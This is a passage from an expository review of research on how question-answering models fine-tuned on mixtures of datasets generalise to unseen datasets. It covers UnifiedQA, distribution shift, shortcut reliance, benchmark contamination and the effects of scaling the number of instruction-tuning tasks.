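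None of these changes had nearly as large an effect as using a better pre-trained model. Among these extractive datasets, systems that were more accurate on the source datasets were generally also more accurate on the unseen ones. The two rankings of the eleven systems, including the two baselines, differ only in three swaps between neighbours. Other researchers later reused the MRQA datasets for different purposes, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

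### Mixing question formats

The training datasets in the experiments above were all extractive. Khashabi and colleagues mixed formats, fine-tuning the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on eight datasets: two versions of SQuAD, the free-form NarrativeQA, the yes/no BoolQ and four multiple-choice sets. They compared the resulting model, UnifiedQA, with four models that were each trained on the datasets of a single format. UnifiedQA's average score on twelve unseen datasets was 60.7, compared with 45.8 for the free-form model, 42.3 for the multiple-choice model, 38.1 for the extractive model and 24.2 for the yes/no model.

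Much of this gap arises because models were tested on answer formats they had not been trained to produce. For example, the yes/no model scored between 0 and 2 on every extractive target. A fairer comparison for UnifiedQA on each target is the model trained on that target's format. These format-matched models average 59.2, which reduces UnifiedQA's advantage from 15 points or more to about 1.5.

UnifiedQA beat the matching model on ten of the twelve targets, usually by two points or less. Its lead was much larger on ROPES, whose questions ask the reader to apply a passage to a new situation, where it scored 67.0 against 43.4 for the extractive model. On ROPES-CS, a version of ROPES that experts altered to break its usual patterns, it scored 45.5 against 29.4. The multiple-choice model scored 61.0 and 44.4 on these two targets, so most of both gains probably came from the multiple-choice data.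 UnifiedQA did much worse on the yes/no part of MultiRC, a set of questions that require reading several sentences, scoring 59.9 against 91.7 for a model trained on BoolQ alone.

The comparison didn't control for the amount of training data, since BoolQ has about 9,000 training questions and the full mixture has several hundred thousand. The choice of the eight sources may also have favoured UnifiedQA. Khashabi and colleagues picked them after a pilot study with a small T5, in which they looked for datasets in other formats that raised scores on particular targets. Eight of the twelve "unseen" datasets were among those targets.

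The leave-one-out test removes one source dataset at a time from the training mixture, which shows more clearly what each source contributed. The removed dataset becomes an unseen target, so the drop in performance on it measures how well the remaining sources cover it.

| Dataset removed | Score on it when in the mixture | Score on it after removal |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 90.2 | 8.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.6 | 47.3 |
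| NarrativeQA | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| RACE | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.0 | 77.8 |
| ARC, hard questions | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| ARC, easy questions | 85.7 | 84.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| MCTest | 95.0 | 95.6 |

BoolQ was the only training dataset with yes/no questions. Without it, the model scored far below the 50 expected from guessing, so it must have mostly answered with something other than "yes" or "no". SQuAD 2.0 was the only training dataset with unanswerable questions. By contrast, removing SQuAD 1.1 made little difference because SQuAD 2.0 covers most of it, and the model did slightly better on MCTest when it was left out of training than when it was included.

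Removing a source never changed the score on any other dataset by more than about two points. In this mixture, each source mostly affected how well the model learned that source's own conventions, and had little effect on the other training datasets. Khashabi and colleagues concluded that a small set of sources is enough if every format is represented. This supports variety of format, but it is weaker evidence about adding more datasets in a format the mixture already has, which UnifiedQA-v2 later did on a larger scale.

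### Adding a missing skill

UnifiedQA scored only 32.5 on DROP, since none of its source datasets contained much arithmetic. Hartill's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, tests the effect of adding training data aimed at this weakness. It compares two versions of BART, a model with about 440 million parameters. One trained on UnifiedQA's source datasets, and the other also trained on two synthetic datasets of number comparisons, partly in symbols and partly in short passages about American football. Each version trained for at most 150,000 steps and sampled its datasets equally, so adding the new datasets left fewer steps for the old ones.

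Adding the synthetic data raised F1, averaged over three runs, from 40.2 to 46.5 on DROP questions with non-numeric answers and from 41.2 to 51.9 on ROPES. The DROP gain was expected, since other researchers had designed the data for DROP. The ROPES gain was less expected, although ROPES questions often depend on words such as "more" and "less". On four other unseen datasets, which didn't need the skill the data taught, scores fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points, and none of these decreases was statistically significant.

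A model can also do well on an unseen dataset because its training data contains nearly the same question. For example, one target question asks for a tool that indicates air pressure, and a training question asks which weather instrument measures it. Hartill therefore repeated the comparison on target questions that did not resemble any training question. DROP still improved from 41.7 to 45.5 and ROPES from 41.9 to 52.6, so memorised answers cannot explain the gains.

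Hartill, Tan and colleagues (2023), in an article also called *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, went much further and trained BART on 79 tasks. They focused on compositional questions, which require the model to combine several facts or numbers. For example, the answer to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" depends on when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Their model scored 40.7 on DROP, compared with 32.5 for UnifiedQA, which has about 25 times as many parameters.

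Which tasks were included mattered more than how many there were. In a variant trained in a single stage on 93 tasks, removing the numerical tasks lowered the DROP score from 38.2 to 29.0. Splitting numbers into separate digits accounted for about five points in the two-stage version, so not all of the advantage over UnifiedQA came from the task mixture.

The 93-task version added 14 datasets that pair training questions with passages found by searching Wikipedia. These passages often contained only part of the evidence or none at all, as they would in real use. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions like the one about Aristotle, the 79-task model's accuracy with retrieved passages was 48.4% and the 93-task model's was 58.9%. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA-v2 got 57.9% without passages, and guessing gets 50%. Some of the improvement came from answer format, because the 79-task model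 often answered with something other than yes or no. When Hartill and colleagues put "Yes or no" before each question, the 79-task model's accuracy rose to 54.9%, and the gain from the extra datasets shrank from 10.5 points to about 4.

Even with this many tasks, skills often did not transfer to a new kind of passage. IIRC is a dataset whose questions come with an incomplete passage, so the model must find the missing facts elsewhere. The 93-task model scored 25.4 F1 on DROP's numerical questions but only 2.9 on IIRC's, even when Hartill and colleagues supplied the right evidence. Fine-tuning on IIRC itself raised this to 67.4, which shows the model could do the calculations. Similarly, it recognised 93% of unanswerable questions when the passages came from the dataset but about 3% when they came from the search.

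One of the additions lowered the score with the right evidence on Musique, a dataset of multi-step questions that also supplied training examples, from 60.8 to 43.8. For 716 of the 1,670 questions on which the model scored zero, its answer was identical to an answer in Musique's training data. Musique has nearly 20,000 training questions but only about 2,000 distinct answers, and questions with the same answer tend to look alike. Leaving out the retrieved-passage version of Musique restored the score to 62.4 and left the other results largely unchanged. Adding a dataset can therefore increase the number of training tasks while mostly teaching the model a shortcut, such as reusing answers from similar training questions.

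### When some target data is available

The results so far are zero-shot, but developers often have some examples from the target, and then the choice of source matters less. Talmor and Berant fine-tuned their models again on up to 15,000 target examples. On WikiHop, this raised the exact match of the model trained on the mixture from 11.7 to 50.5. A model trained only on WikiHop got 52.9, so the other sources didn't help here, and the poor zero-shot score came from the unfamiliar form of the questions.

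On most targets, training on a source dataset first helped, by 21% on average for DocQA and 7% for BERT. With BERT, training first on the mixture of sources came within 0.3% of using the best single source. With source training, a model needed only 49% of the target's examples to reach 95% of its final score, against 86% without it. However, in half of the ten cases that Talmor and Berant plotted, training on the target alone was better after 30,000 to 50,000 target examples.

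The advantage was even smaller with the much larger T5. Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned UnifiedQA and plain T5 on seven datasets outside UnifiedQA's training mixture. Starting from UnifiedQA added 0.7 points on average and nothing on two of the seven. These studies used different target datasets and metrics, so they don't establish a trend, but they are consistent with the idea that better pre-training already teaches much of what the source datasets would.

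### Newer base models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the equal-volume test, which compares training on individual question-answering sources with training on a mixture of the same total size, using a current base model. Recent work still trains on several datasets and tests on others. *Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (2026), a study of models that use a search engine, trained on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique and tested on three other multi-step datasets. Such a test measures how well one mixture generalises, but isolating the effect of mixing would also require models trained on each source alone.

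*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) comes closer to the single-source half of the 2019 design, but it covers a wider range of tasks and no reading comprehension. It fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on the other datasets. The value of a training dataset still depends heavily on the test dataset. Training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, raised accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 9.8% to 45.0%, but lowered accuracy on classifying the sentiment of product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart from 63.6% to 46.1%.

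The nearest thing to a replication on question answering is an experiment in *R1-Searcher* (2025). It used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B base model to look up facts with a search tool before answering. One version was trained on HotpotQA, one on 2WikiMultiHopQA and one on both. All three were tested on Bamboogle, an unseen set of questions that search engines answer badly. The HotpotQA version scored 55.1 F1, the 2WikiMultiHopQA version 39.4 and the mixed version 57.7.

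The model trained on the mixture again scored far above the model trained on the worse source and close to the one trained on the better source. Here it also beat the single-source models on the source datasets, scoring 71.9 against 67.2 on HotpotQA and 63.7 against 48.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 48.2 is odd, because the model trained only on HotpotQA scored 54.7 on the same questions. *R1-Searcher* attributes this to the lack of variety in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which led the model to overfit, earning high rewards in training but scoring poorly in testing.

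It is unclear whether the single-source versions trained on as many questions as the mixture, so training-set size may explain part of the result. By exact match, the mixture also answered only two more of Bamboogle's 125 questions correctly than the version trained on HotpotQA alone.

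## What counts as out-of-distribution in question answering

"Unseen" means only that a dataset was not used in fine-tuning. It may be nearly identical to a source dataset or have almost nothing in common with the sources. The table lists five kinds of shift, ordered roughly by how much of what a model learned in fine-tuning still applies.

| Kind of shift | Source → target | What changes | What stays |
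|---|---|---|---|
| New text | SQuAD → SQuAD-style questions on Amazon reviews | where the passages come from | how people wrote the questions, and copied answers |
| New question style | SQuAD → Natural Questions | the questions are real Google searches | Wikipedia passages, copied answers |
| New format | SQuAD → BoolQ | the answer is yes or no | a passage to read |
| New skill | SQuAD → DROP | the answer needs arithmetic or comparison | Wikipedia passages |
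| New kind of task | Amazon reviews → Social IQa | the model must write a question, where it used to label a review positive or negative | text in, text out |

### How much accuracy each shift costs

Even the nearest kind of shift, where almost nothing but the source text changes, can affect scores by very different amounts. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated SQuAD's procedure for writing questions on four new collections of text and tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on them. On average, F1 differed from the original score by only 1.5 points on new Wikipedia articles, but fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. Their F1 fell by 0.1 points on the New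 York Times articles, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, so the new questions were not much harder for people.

The range is wider still among established datasets. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa-Large, an improved relative of BERT, on SQuAD alone. Its exact-match score was 87.9 on new SQuAD questions, 58.4 on Natural Questions, 46.9 on NewsQA, 45.2 on TriviaQA, 33.8 on AdversarialQA (a set written to mislead such models) and about 19 on SearchQA. The model had not seen the last five datasets in training, though they all use the same extractive format as SQuAD.

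The size of these losses doesn't follow the order of the table. SearchQA changes both the text and the question style, since it pairs quiz clues with web snippets, and the model's score drops far more on it than on Natural Questions. A new format can lower scores more than a new skill does, yet the loss can be easier to fix. UnifiedQA trained without BoolQ, for example, failed on it mostly because it didn't answer "yes" or "no". Some of the loss may also come from the target dataset itself. Miller and colleagues point out that human F1 differs by ten points between SQuAD and NewsQA.

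When a model is fine-tuned on a mixture of datasets, how far a test set is out of distribution depends on the whole mixture. BoolQ, for example, is far from SQuAD but close to any mixture that contains another yes/no dataset. If a varied mixture raises "OOD accuracy" only because it contains data more similar to the test sets, the gain is useful when those sets resemble what users will ask, but it is weaker evidence of a general skill than the term implies.

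### Fine-tuning that helps under one shift and hurts under another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 at three distances from its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned it on one dataset at a time, using 2,000 to 6,000 examples. Two of the five tasks involved writing text, either a summary of an article or a question to fit a given passage and answer. The other three were classification tasks, in which the model judged the sentiment of a review, whether two sentences mean the same, or whether one text follows from another. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original Llama 2, which was given worked examples in its prompt where the task needed them.

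| Tested on | After fine-tuning on a writing task | After fine-tuning on a classification task |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, similar data | usually better than the original | better, except slightly worse on sentiment |
| Same task, different data | worse than the original | better, except about equal on sentiment |
| Classification tasks, from a different task | mostly no harm | sometimes better, sometimes worse |
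| Writing tasks, from a different task | little change or worse | almost zero |

Fine-tuning would appear to help in a study limited to the first row, and to hurt in one limited to the writing tasks in the second row. The scores in the last row are near zero because models fine-tuned on classification kept printing labels such as "positive" when the prompt asked for a summary. Rewording the prompt got the sentiment model to write summaries again, but the model still failed at writing questions.

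Part of the contrast between writing and classification comes from the scoring. For classification, Yang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels and took the highest, so a model could not lose points for answering in the wrong form. On a writing task, it could lose nearly all its points that way. The scoring method can matter in the same way in question answering, where a problem of answer style that would lower exact-match scores will not show up in multiple-choice scoring by probability.

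These runs show that a result at one distance from the training data is poor evidence about results at another. They don't show how training-task diversity affects generalisation, because none of them trained on a mixture of tasks or on question answering. Whether two datasets count as different domains is also a matter of judgement. Yang and colleagues treated two collections of news summaries as different domains, mainly because one has single-sentence summaries and the other has summaries of several sentences.

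### When better OOD accuracy is just better accuracy

A training method that raises accuracy on an unseen dataset may have made the model better at handling unfamiliar data, or better at reading comprehension in general. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They evaluated more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 question-answering datasets. SQuAD was the source of all question-answering training data and worked examples, and the other 15 datasets were targets.

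Awadalla and colleagues plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 on the 15 targets. After rescaling to stretch scores near 0 and 100, models fine-tuned in the ordinary way fell close to one line, so a model's SQuAD score predicted its average target score well. Nearly all of these models scored lower on the targets than on SQuAD. They therefore measure "effective robustness", which is how far a model's OOD score lies above the score the line predicts from its in-distribution score.

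Miller and colleagues found that, across their models, each extra point of F1 on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews. An ordinary improvement of 2 points on SQuAD would therefore be expected to come with about 2.7 points on Amazon reviews. A method with that SQuAD gain would need to gain clearly more than 2.7 points on Amazon reviews to count as adding robustness, because a larger gain on unfamiliar text is already part of the usual pattern.

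By this standard, most of what Awadalla and colleagues tested made no noticeable difference. The type of transformer didn't matter, and among the BERT and GPT-2 models neither did size. Methods that train only a small set of parameters, such as LoRA and adapters, also made no noticeable difference, nor did RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to make models more robust.

Three approaches did depart from it:

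- Zero-shot inference, with no fine-tuning at all.
- Few-shot prompting, with one or four SQuAD examples.
- Fine-tuning on a small number of SQuAD examples to write out the answer as text. The usual method at the time added a new component that marked where the answer starts and ends in the passage, and with that component a small training set gave no such advantage.

All three leave the pre-trained model nearly unchanged. For the GPT models in the last group, effective robustness shrank as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Yang and colleagues found a compatible result in Llama 2, where adding worked examples to the training prompts for writing tasks improved results on unfamiliar data and changed the parameters less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

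A model can be above the line without being more accurate. The best fully fine-tuned model and the best few-shot-prompted model had similar scores on the targets, although the fine-tuned one scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD. A developer who cares only about the targets would have no reason to prefer either.

Some of the 15 targets differed from the average. Models scored about as well on new Wikipedia questions as on SQuAD. Gains on SQuAD brought much smaller gains on SearchQA than on the other targets. Fine-tuned models improved quickly on DROP only after they had passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD.

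Awadalla and colleagues never varied the source dataset, so their line does not rule out an effect of mixtures. Variety adds robustness only if a mixture improves accuracy on unseen datasets by more than the model's in-distribution score would predict. Few of the experiments in the previous section allow that check. The MRQA competition came closest, and its systems ranked almost the same on source datasets as on unseen ones.

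### Shortcuts that several datasets share

A high score on an unseen dataset is evidence of a general skill only if shortcuts that happen to work on the training dataset fail on the unseen one. If the word-matching shortcut in the earlier invented example had also worked on the unseen dataset, it would have scored higher than the sounder rule on an OOD test.

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether this happens with real data, using ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They measured how much each model relied on five shortcuts documented in earlier research, such as choosing a phrase near the question's words, choosing the first name in the passage for a "who" question, and expecting answers of a certain length.

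The measurement splits SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut would answer correctly and those it wouldn't, then computes the relative drop in accuracy between the groups. The length shortcut mattered most, with drops of 10% to 17%. For the shortcut based on closeness to the question's words, BERT-Base's drop was 11.6%.

They then ranked the ten models by their scores on each dataset and again by how little they relied on shortcuts. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Separately, they trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured how much each trained model relied on shortcuts.

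| Dataset | τ between scores on it and freedom from shortcuts | Average drop without shortcuts after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(Elsewhere the same paper gives 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA, which doesn't change the order.)

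SearchQA and Natural Questions were worse than the ordinary SQuAD test for judging reliance on these shortcuts. A τ of 0.09 means the two rankings agree on about 55% of pairs, close to chance. T5-Large had the best score on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, yet it lost 4.7% on average when shortcuts were unavailable, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model. Small differences at the top of the table mean less, because ten models give only 45 pairs and the gap between 0.70 and 0.87 reflects about four of them.

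The right-hand column is the evidence for shared shortcuts. Its drops are all on SQuAD questions, so a model trained on TriviaQA had learned shortcuts that also work on SQuAD, and it relied on them about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD did. TriviaQA was also the best dataset for testing, so a dataset that is good for detecting shortcuts is not necessarily good for training. Adding TriviaQA to SQuAD increases the number of sources and the variety of questions but does not remove the shared shortcuts.

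Two papers that look beyond question answering offer explanations for the tight link between in-distribution and OOD accuracy in many benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes it to test sets in which the misleading patterns don't change in a way that hurts the model. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to averaging over dissimilar examples, which can hide groups of examples where the link breaks down. Either could explain part of the linear trend that Awadalla and colleagues found, though nobody seems to have tested this on their 350 models.

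### Datasets that the base model may already have seen

All of this assumes that a target left out of fine-tuning is new to the model. For current models it often isn't, because pre-training text from the web can contain the test questions, their answers or the passages. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes this as training on the test set, which makes scores hard to interpret.

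Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, measured the overlap by building an index that searches 46 terabytes of text for exact matches. They cut each test item into overlapping 50-character stretches and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the stretches occurred in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty items in five datasets.

| Test set | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Web crawl 2025-05 | Web crawl 2025-08 |
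|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| CoQA | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| ARC, hard questions | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |

SQuAD's 40.1% reflects overlap in passages, because Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question in reading-comprehension sets. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which people copy all over the web. A model trained on a passage has some advantage, but it has not necessarily seen the questions paired with their answers. The figures for OpenBookQA, ARC and MMLU are more worrying because they count questions. Across all the dirty items found in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% had both the question and the correct answer in the text. Exact matching also misses paraphrases and translations, so the true overlap could be higher.

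Pre-training can make a benchmark less out-of-distribution even when none of its items leak into the training data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 70 billion tokens each, varying how closely the documents' word frequencies matched those of seven commonsense benchmarks. Accuracy on those seven rose as the match got closer, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. Some developers also deliberately put question-answering text into pre-training. The pre-training corpus for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, includes such text, and anyone can download and search it. Outsiders can't do this for models whose training data is secret.

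Fine-tuning mixtures can still be compared when the base model has memorised some of the target dataset. If two copies of the same base model train on different mixtures, both start with the same memorised material. This inflates both scores by largely the same amount, so it has little effect on the difference between them. A five-point lead for the more varied mixture would then still be evidence that the mixture made a difference.

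The reply fails if one mixture brings out those memories better than the other. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this by planting five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (programming) early in a further 25 billion tokens of pre-training. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Similarly, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* concludes that many large models have forgotten data from the beginning of training.

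After fine-tuning on each benchmark's clean training questions, however, the contaminated models pulled ahead again, usually by more than two points and by as much as four. With ordinary fine-tuning, the lead appeared only on the leaked benchmark, but with reinforcement learning, a smaller lead also appeared on similar benchmarks that had not leaked. These gaps are as large as many of the gains from mixing in the previous section. UnifiedQA's advantage over models trained on the matching format, for instance, was about 1.5 points. A varied mixture is more likely to include something that resembles a leaked test, so a model trained on it could score higher through recall and appear to have generalised.

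Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a case where this kind of comparison misled researchers. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right, improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the mathematics test MATH-500. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a mathematics test released after Qwen2.5, the rate was zero for both models. They then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training from the same starting model. Correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They recommend testing on uncontaminated data and on more than one family of models, which a comparison of two mixtures can do with modest extra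 effort.

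## Accuracy on trained and unseen tasks as the mixture grows

Most of the results so far concern datasets the model never trained on, but a developer who fine-tunes a model for a known job usually cares at least as much about accuracy on the datasets it trained on. Adding a dataset to the mixture can raise that accuracy by teaching a skill the other datasets also need, or lower it by using up training steps or model capacity. Two experiments measured accuracy on both trained and unseen tasks at several model sizes, one with up to 20 question-answering datasets and the other with up to about 1,800 tasks of many kinds.

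### Eight question-answering datasets or twenty

Removing SQuAD 1.1 from UnifiedQA's mixture made little difference because SQuAD 2.0 remained. That did not show whether adding many more datasets in the same formats would help. In *UnifiedQA-v2*, Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) raised the number of source datasets from 8 to 20 without adding a format. The 12 additions include NewsQA, Natural Questions, DROP and ROPES, two more yes/no sets and five multiple-choice sets, most of them about everyday situations. They fine-tuned T5 at all five sizes and compared each model with the original UnifiedQA of the same size.

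The table shows how many points the average score changed when the mixture grew from 8 datasets to 20. The trained datasets are those that both versions trained on, and the unseen datasets are about two dozen that neither version trained on.

| T5 size (parameters) | Trained datasets | Trained, without NarrativeQA | Unseen datasets | Unseen, without ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million) | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
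| Base (220 million) | +1.5 | +0.3 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| Large (770 million) | +2.7 | +1.6 | +4.5 | +2.7 |
| 3 billion | +0.6 | +0.8 | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| 11 billion | +0.8 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +1.9 |

(The paper's introduction puts the large model's gain on trained datasets at 4.2 points, but the individual scores give 2.7.)

Both averages rose at every model size, and the unseen average always rose more than the trained one. However, one trained and one unseen dataset inflate these averages. On NarrativeQA, whose questions are about books and film scripts, the base-size model scored 49.8 in the original version and 60.4 in v2. The original models' scores rose sharply from 51.6 at the large size to 66.2 at 3 billion parameters, while the v2 models scored 63.2 and 65.6 at those sizes. The smaller original models apparently had particular trouble with this dataset, so the improvement is weak evidence that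 variety helps in general.

On the unseen side, the outlier is ReCoRD, where the model must supply a name missing from a sentence about a news article. The large model's score there rose from 26.1 to 60.1. The added NewsQA questions also use news articles, which may explain part of the jump. Without these two datasets, the gains on unseen data shrink but remain at every size, while the small model's gain on trained data turns into a slight loss. (The last column covers the 22 other unseen datasets with individual scores, which is not quite the set behind the published averages.)

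Scores on single datasets sometimes fell much more than the averages suggest. The base model's score fell on the test sets of five of its nine training datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, where it went from 78.1 to 74.7. The small model dropped from 80.0 to 72.8 on MCTest, the children's stories dataset. The two largest models also scored lower on a few training datasets, but by less than a point each time.

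Scores rose most reliably on the small ARC datasets. ARC's easy science questions include only about 2,000 training examples, and scores on them rose by 4.2, 5.5, 4.6, 2.7 and 1.5 points, in order from the smallest model to the largest. Scores on SQuAD 1.1, which has about 87,000 examples, changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 points. Small datasets have more to gain from related data because a model can already learn most of what it needs from a large one.

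The 11-billion-parameter model's gain on trained data is less certain than it appears in the table. More than half of it comes from RACE, where the original model scores 84.3 and the new one 88.6. The 2020 study reported 87.3 for the original model on RACE, and with that score the average gain would be about 0.4 points instead of 0.8.

Khashabi and colleagues also trained UnifiedQA-v2 for longer, testing it after 250,000 steps and the original after 100,000, because spot checks had indicated that the larger collection needed more training. If v2 sampled its 20 datasets equally, as the original did its 8, each dataset supplied 12,500 steps' worth of examples in both models.

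Because each dataset got as much training in the mixture of twenty as in the mixture of eight, the base model's lower score on SQuAD 2.0 cannot come from less practice on it. The other datasets may have competed for the model's capacity, or the model may have been tested at a step where its SQuAD 2.0 score happened to be low. The larger mixture got 2.5 times as much training overall, so the experiment doesn't show that twenty datasets beat eight with the same total training. Khashabi and colleagues also left open whether the gains reflect better language understanding or memorised common questions.

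### From eight tasks to about 1,800

Instruction tuning made much larger mixtures possible, because it isn't limited to question answering. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, studied a Google collection called Flan 2022, which merges several earlier collections. They fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the whole collection. (The paper gives its size as both 1,836 and 1,873 tasks.)

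Every subset contained the same eight tasks, so accuracy on these trained tasks could be measured as others were added to the mixture. Four are question-answering sets: BoolQ, the easy and hard parts of ARC, and a set of middle-school science exams. The other four require the model to judge whether one statement follows from another. The unseen test was MMLU, which consists of 57 multiple-choice exams in subjects including the sciences, humanities, business and health.

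Accuracy on the eight trained tasks rose at first, peaked at around 200 tasks in total, and then declined. The larger models peaked later and declined less. Accuracy on MMLU rose log-linearly, which means roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(number of tasks)

so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. Going from 800 to 1,600 tasks helped about as much as going from 8 to 16, though it took a hundred times as many new tasks. Only the smallest model reached its best MMLU score before the full collection. Longpre and colleagues present these results as curves, so the shapes are clearer than the size of the declines.

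The decline most likely happens because each task gets a smaller share of a fixed training budget as the mixture grows. The table shows this dilution for a hypothetical budget of one million examples, divided equally among the tasks.

| Tasks in the mixture | Examples per task | Combined share of the eight tracked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 125,000 | 100% |
| 25 | 40,000 | 32% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 4% |
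| 1,836 | about 545 | 0.4% |

The real shares were different, because Flan 2022 weights its sources unequally. The estimate still makes the rise in accuracy more surprising than the later fall. With equal shares, going from 8 to 200 tasks would cut the eight tracked tasks' share of training by about 96%, yet the models got better at them. Over that range, learning from other tasks helped more than the lost repetition hurt. Beyond 200 tasks, the added tasks apparently taught the models little more that helped with the eight, and the shrinking share began to lower accuracy.

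The experiment does not separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of their variety, because larger random subsets also cover more kinds of task. Longpre and colleagues warn that their analysis treats all tasks as equal, and that adding many tasks from one source may stop helping.

### Weighting the sources

The downside of a large mixture depends partly on how the developer weights its sources. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies 1,556 tasks to Flan 2022, while the original 2021 FLAN collection supplies 62. If every task had an equal share, Super-NaturalInstructions would far outweigh the 2021 collection. Longpre and colleagues gave Super-NaturalInstructions about 25% of the mixture and a group built around the 2021 collection about 46%.

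They then removed one component of the training recipe at a time and retrained the 3-billion-parameter model. The scores below are for prompts without worked examples. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks that the model had not trained on.

| Version of the recipe | Eight trained tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 73.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
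| Without balanced weights | 71.2 | 45.4 | 15.1 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 18.4 |
| Without answers that show reasoning steps | 73.3 | 47.5 | 18.2 |
| Without worked examples in training prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 27.6 |

Balanced weights raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the trained tasks and, among unseen tasks, by 4.9 points on MMLU and 11.1 on BIG-Bench Hard. A developer who compared a small mixture with a large, badly weighted one could therefore mistake the effect of bad weighting for harm from task diversity.

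Reversed tasks, such as writing the question that fits a given answer, add variety with especially little effort. Leaving them out lowered the MMLU score by 8.6 points and didn't change results on the trained tasks, even though the collection already had more than a thousand other tasks. Longpre and colleagues also found that training on a mix of prompts with and without worked examples improved accuracy on both kinds. They had expected a trade-off, particularly in small models.

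The benefit of weighting appears smaller in a second set of runs, where moving from equal weights for each source to the tuned weights added 1.5 points on the trained tasks and 0.8 on MMLU. In the same runs, the number of tasks in a source was a poor guide to its value. Leaving out Super-NaturalInstructions, which has most of the tasks, raised the trained-task score by 1.0 point and lowered MMLU by 0.5. Leaving out the 2021 collection lowered the two scores by 9.6 and 1.6 points. The 9.6-point drop overstates how much the 2021 collection helps other tasks, because the collection contains most of the eight tracked tasks and leaving it out removed some of their own training data.

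### Other experiments on adding tasks

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 also increased the number of training tasks, though two of them measured accuracy only on unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues kept three kinds of task out of training (closed-book question answering, commonsense reasoning, and judging whether one statement follows from another) and added the other seven one at a time. Average accuracy on the three unseen kinds rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. The model had 137 billion parameters, and versions with 8 billion or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after instruction tuning.

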